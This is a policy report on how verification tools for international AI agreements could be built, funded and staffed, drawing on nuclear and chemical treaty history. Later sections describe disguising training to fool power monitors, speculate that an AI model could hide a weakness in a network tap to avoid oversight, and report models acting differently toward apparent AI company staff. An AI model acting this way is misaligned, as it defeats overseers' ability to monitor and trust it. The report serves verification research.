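Verifiers can build some of their equipment from ordinary parts. Besides glass splitters, Cankaya's design uses a pulsed LED to send data across the boundary between the two sides' equipment and a light sensor to receive it, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. This lets each side connect its own electronics without letting them touch the other side's. A university could buy such parts for an experiment, whereas only governments could supply nuclear explosions.

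Commercial demand could be the most lasting advantage. Businesses already buy secure computing to protect their data, and FAR.AI expects that customers, regulators and insurers may want stronger evidence about how developers train and test AI systems. Taylor describes how the US government created a market for trustworthy encryption products. Since 1995, NIST has run a programme that checks these products against a federal standard, and government purchasing gave manufacturers a reason to meet it. Taylor wants federal agencies to buy AI systems on similar terms, with evidence of which limits have been checked and how.

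Civilian users helped make the modern seismograph network less dependent on one military sponsor, and paying customers could do the same for AI verification tools. But most of those customers are willing to trust the chip's manufacturer, so a product designed for them could leave out the protections that rival states would need.

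## How quickly could AI verification capacity be built?

Governments could start rough checks on known AI data centres within months of agreeing to them. Developing devices that two rival states could both rely on would probably take three to five years, and only if AI verification got much more money than it does now. That estimate combines published guesses about AI verification tools with how long older verification communities took to make similar steps.

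### Where the time went in older fields

| Step | Dates | Time | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkner panel's advice to the start of Vela Uniform | March to September 1959 | About 6 months | A budget decision |
| Vela's start to the first standard seismograph station | September 1959 to October 1961 | About 2 years | Design, manufacture and preparation |
| First station to 89 stations | October 1961 to December 1963 | About 2 years | Installation |
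| Theory of muffled explosions to a nuclear test of it | 1958 to December 1966 | About 8 years | Political delays, then two explosions in sequence |
| Private agreement to American seismologists recording in Kazakhstan | May to July 1986 | About 2 months | Preparation and travel |
| Group of Scientific Experts to a signed test-ban treaty | July 1976 to September 1996 | 20 years | Mostly waiting for governments to negotiate |
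| Signing of the chemical treaty to the first inspections | January 1993 to mid-1997 | About 4½ years | Mostly ratification, with 20 weeks of training at the end |
| Rules for chemical laboratories to a working network | May 1997 to June 1999 | About 2 years | Repeated proficiency tests |

Money helped most with equipment. With Vela Uniform funding, technicians opened 89 seismograph stations in about four years. But the hardest instrument to develop already existed, so much of the engineering had been done before those four years began. AI verifiers still have to design devices that two hostile governments would both accept.

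Money also produced chemical inspectors quickly, but only because the 20-week course could build on the recruits' years of experience.

American seismologists reached Kazakhstan two months after a private agreement, but Soviet governments had refused them permission for decades before that. The 20 years between the founding of the Group of Scientific Experts and the test-ban treaty are likewise a poor guide to how long the technical work took, because more funding could not have made the negotiators start sooner.

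Some experiments also had to happen in sequence. The testers in Mississippi needed one explosion to make a cavity before they could set off another inside it. More money could have paid for several pairs of explosions in different kinds of rock, but it wouldn't have removed the wait within each pair. AI researchers also have to work in sequence when they build a device, let attackers break it and then redesign it, but they can repeat the cycle much more often than people who have to drill a shaft for each test.

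### Estimates for AI tools

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce various tools. They assumed political will similar to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of their estimates.

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start at once |
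| Register of chips, owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Sensors that recognise approved jobs | Less than 2 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Chips that report their location to distant servers | 2–4 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust for re-running jobs | No figure, but possibly years of collaboration |

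New chips take longest partly because they have to replace a large share of the chips already in use. Adding a device to existing chips avoids that wait. If engineers took one to three years to develop such a device, and the two sides then spent two years attacking it and testing it together, the total would be three to five years. The two-year figure is a guess based on two precedents. The chemical laboratories took about two years to form a tested network, and American and Soviet scientists took about as long to get from the first seismic stations in Kazakhstan to measuring nuclear explosions together.

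The weak point of these estimates is their starting date, because two years later the effort they assumed has not begun. Scher and Thiergart rated a tool as moderately difficult if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. A field of 40 people would need five years to do 200 person-years of work, even if they divided it perfectly. Paying 200 experts $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, at least seven times the grants identified for AI verification.

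The task also gets harder while engineers work on it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in one year would need about 370 three years later. A monitoring system that took three years to build might have to detect projects 1/27 the size its designers planned for.

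A few cheap steps lose much of their value if governments delay them. Officials can set up a chip register in months, but chips that changed hands before it existed are much harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart also advised governments not to put AI data centres at sensitive military sites, where they would later be reluctant to admit inspectors.

### Who could pay for the work and do it

A government programme on the scale of Vela Uniform would remove the shortage of money. Vela cost an average of about $210 million a year in today's dollars, enough to employ about 840 engineers at $250,000 each if none of it went on equipment. That is about 20 times the number of people now working mainly on AI verification between states, so the programme could not sensibly spend the whole sum in its first year. It could begin with work that needs no treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilot projects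 with willing companies and AI safety institutes, and having companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a government contest attack proposed devices.

Vela's history also shows the danger of relying on one sponsor, since ARPA later cut its seismic budget by three-quarters. Chinese officials might distrust a device that the Pentagon had paid for, though that problem may be manageable. The United States alone developed CargoScan, a scanning system used at Soviet nuclear facilities, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that corrected a guest on its AI verification podcast episode who had called the system a joint American-Soviet development. A rival can sometimes accept a foreign device if it can examine what the device does, but this one example doesn't show that China would accept an American network tap, which would sit much closer to its secrets.

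Scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 wanted money from many countries instead. The meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and its participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, with contributions from states, philanthropists and companies, that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The statement gives no figure, but if that spending were $100 billion a year, even a thousandth of it would be $100 million, close to Vela's first budget in today's money.

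Having several sponsors would protect researchers if one withdrew. The IAEA already relies on 24 national support programmes, but it can tell these donors what its inspectors need. AI has no inspectorate that could do this. The Venice funds would also pay for basic safety research, which has many more applicants than verification and could take most of the money. The meeting's best asset may be its Chinese participants. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, one of its conveners, said that governments including China's had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy.

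A country without leading AI companies could provide a place to test the tools. The Lowy Institute makes this case for Australia, which has no such companies to favour and no advanced programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. The Australian government could support voluntary trials at the country's 160 data centres and another 90 in development. One trial could test whether measuring power use can distinguish training from other work. Australia also hosts 21 of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities, and in 1996 it took the draft treaty to the UN General Assembly after one state had blocked it in Geneva.

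This route has good precedents. Two Swedish researchers prompted the creation of the Group of Scientific Experts, and Finland started work on chemical verification 20 years before there was a treaty. But neither Sweden nor Finland was a US ally at the time. Australia is one, and the Lowy Institute accepts that Beijing would probably not see it as neutral. Norway may be the closer comparison, because it belonged to NATO and built its seismic array with the United States. Its agreement allowed open sharing of the data, so other countries could check for themselves what the array recorded. Australian trials would be more credible in China if Chinese engineers could take part and publish what they found.

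Much of the staff would have to come from neighbouring fields. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes network taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, which are jobs for hardware engineers more than for AI safety researchers. Harry Sonnemann's move from underwater microphones to the Montana seismic array shows how useful such outsiders can be. If chemical inspection is any guide, experienced engineers could learn what they need in months. But the few people who know the subject well enough to teach them and lead the teams are also building the first devices.

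### Auditors first

Domestic auditors of AI companies could be ready before treaty verifiers, because laws are starting to create demand for domestic audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for copying other industries, where independent auditors read confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. It is hard to get enough auditors without letting the companies choose and pay their own.

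The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to them. The chemical weapons inspectorate similarly designates laboratories and sends them samples. But AI auditors have no agreed proficiency test, so the clearinghouse would at first have to judge them largely on their qualifications and past work.

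The clearinghouse would stop a company from picking a friendly auditor, but it could do less about the small pool of people that auditors draw on. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another AI evaluator. In such a small field, two randomly chosen auditors may not give independent opinions. Fees would be a steadier source of money than donations only if companies could not easily opt out after a bad report. Politics is also a risk, because the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight and the Federation of American Scientists, whose clearinghouse it is, warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

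Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the audits while private organisations build up their staff. They had not released the text by mid-November, when Irwin described the plan. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

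The chemical inspectorate managed a similar transition by relying on training from 14 countries until it had experienced inspectors of its own. Jacobs and Beyer's plan would need the American government to do what those 14 countries did. Irwin reports that many supporters of private auditing chose it because they expected government to be too slow and too exposed to politics. The plan therefore depends on the government hiring good testers quickly, while the new audit firms, METR and the AI companies also want them.

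The number of testers needed could be large. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, and that auditors with a desk at the company will make friends and find it harder to criticise. Moving auditors between companies would reduce that risk but lose experience, as the chemical inspectorate found when a tenure policy forced it to replace staff.

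Domestic audits would still help treaty verifiers. Scher and Thiergart note that many tools work for both domestic and international verification, and that companies are easier to check than states because they have fewer ways to cheat and their staff are more likely to report it. For example, a chip designed to be bad at training might be enough to enforce a domestic rule, even if a determined government could get round its limits. Auditors could practise with such tools years before anyone trusted them to withstand a rival's intelligence service.

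### Crude checks in the meantime

If two governments agreed to stop AI training next month, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a LessWrong contributor who is not an expert. Better tools would then let the data centres reopen.

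A closed data centre is easy to verify. Any substantial power use by the chips is a violation, so inspectors don't have to tell training from ordinary use. They can count the chips, install cameras and return for further inspections. They still can't rule out a hidden site, and they have to make sure nobody swaps the chips in a closed building for dummies.

The drawback is cost. Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and last five years. The chips lose about $1.2 billion in value every year, or $3.3 million a day, whether or not anyone uses them. Closing this one site for 64 days would waste as much money as Vela Uniform spent in an average year.

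Governments have accepted crude solutions before. The 1963 treaty banned only the nuclear tests that they could already detect from a distance. The AI equivalent would be to ban new training and let companies keep running existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, explains that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, its drafters did not think that existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement now looks doubtful, because METR has since found signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A ban on training alone could now leave much AI development untouched.

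The draft would let chip production continue under monitoring, but it mentions ending production or destroying chips as an alternative. It would also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites. This might make the agreement easier to accept, though the drafters concede that it could look unfair.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to reopen some sites before the best tools are ready. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code and watch a data centre run approved jobs while sensors recorded its power use and the traffic between chips. After they left, software would compare later readings with those recordings. To protect secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site and limit their contact with home for a time. What they had learned might be out of date after a few months or a couple of years.

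A government could disguise training by imitating the readings of approved work. If training normally kept chips 40 percent busy and answering users kept them 20 percent busy, the government could slow its training until the chips were only 20 percent busy. The training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept. Scher and Thiergart were optimistic that labelled recordings from the actual site would make such disguises harder, but nobody had tried to cheat in previous experiments.

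### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could take over much of the software work. They can look for flaws in a design, invent violations for testers to plant, and write the programs that re-run jobs. They already help with investigations. METR used AI agents for much of its analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, and Hall and Thompson report that it had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR described the agents as often unreliable.

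The work other than design and programming limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a three-year project consists of one year of design and programming and two years of manufacturing, installation and joint trials. If AI made the design and programming ten times faster, that year would shrink to about five weeks, but the project would still take 2.1 years. AI could speed up parts of the trials too, but a Chinese engineer would still need permission to enter an American data centre.

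Rival governments would also have reason to distrust verification tools designed by AI. The best AI systems come from the companies that the tools would monitor. An American model might hide a weakness in a network tap because its developer wanted one there, or because the model had learned to avoid oversight. Chinese officials would worry about both possibilities. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but verifiers have to plan for it.

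They could partly address the problem by checking the work instead of trusting its author. If an AI system wrote a program and a mathematical proof that the program met an agreed specification, each side could check the proof with its own simple software. Each could also have its own AI systems search the design for flaws. A proof would not show that the specification was right or that the factory had built the device as designed. Engineers would still have to take samples apart, which is another reason to keep the devices simple.

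AI systems may also behave differently depending on who they think is using them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that leading models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. The effect was small on average, according to Krywko, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. A verifier could not assume that a model that worked honestly for its developer would do the same for an inspector.

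Scher and Thiergart hope that both sides might eventually trust one AI system to examine secret models and report only a verdict. They say this would require favourable developments in AI. They also warn that it may be very difficult to build tools that resist cheats who have highly capable AI. AI may therefore help developers build the first version of a tool sooner without helping them build a trustworthy version much sooner.

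### Whether to build before there is a treaty

The Center for Humane Technology introduces its podcast episode by saying that countries agreed to nuclear limits largely because of technology, and that the agreements were impossible until engineers had built the means to verify them. It concludes that AI verification technology has to come first.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear policy analyst Panda and James McKeon, interprets the same history differently. It argues that technology limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles were political, both within and between countries. Panda expects the same for AI. Daley likewise argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. The test-ban record fits this view better, since a complete ban came long after seismologists had solved most of their part of the problem.

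But political conditions can change faster than engineers can build verification tools. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to relatively quick international cooperation. After a comparable AI disaster, leaders might want an agreement within months, and they would have to choose from whatever tools existed. Panda also urges technical preparation now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

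A rough calculation suggests that early research is worth funding even though the tools might never be used. Three years of work at Vela's average rate would cost about $630 million. If a sudden treaty closed ten data centres like the one described above for three years while engineers built the missing tools, the idle chips would lose $36 billion in value. Early research that avoided the closure would pay for itself if the chance of such a treaty were above about 2 percent. If the tools had only an even chance of suiting the treaty, that threshold would rise to 3.5 percent. The calculation leaves out the value of the lost computing, which would strengthen the case. It also assumes that governments would otherwise accept closures on that scale, and many would probably refuse to sign.

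The risk of building the wrong thing is harder to dismiss. This happened to American seismologists, who had long concentrated on distant explosions, work that suited the 1996 treaty poorly. AI verifiers who concentrate on large training runs could find that negotiators care more about what existing models are doing. They can reduce this risk by working first on parts that many agreements would need, such as chip registers, tamper-proof enclosures and sealed clusters for re-running jobs. The processor that Scher and Thiergart discuss would also help, because governments could decide later which rules it should check.

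A device flexible enough to check any rule could also help a government watch its own companies and citizens, or let one country switch off another's chips. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Engineers would need to build those limits into the first devices, because a government that already had wider powers would have little reason to give them up.
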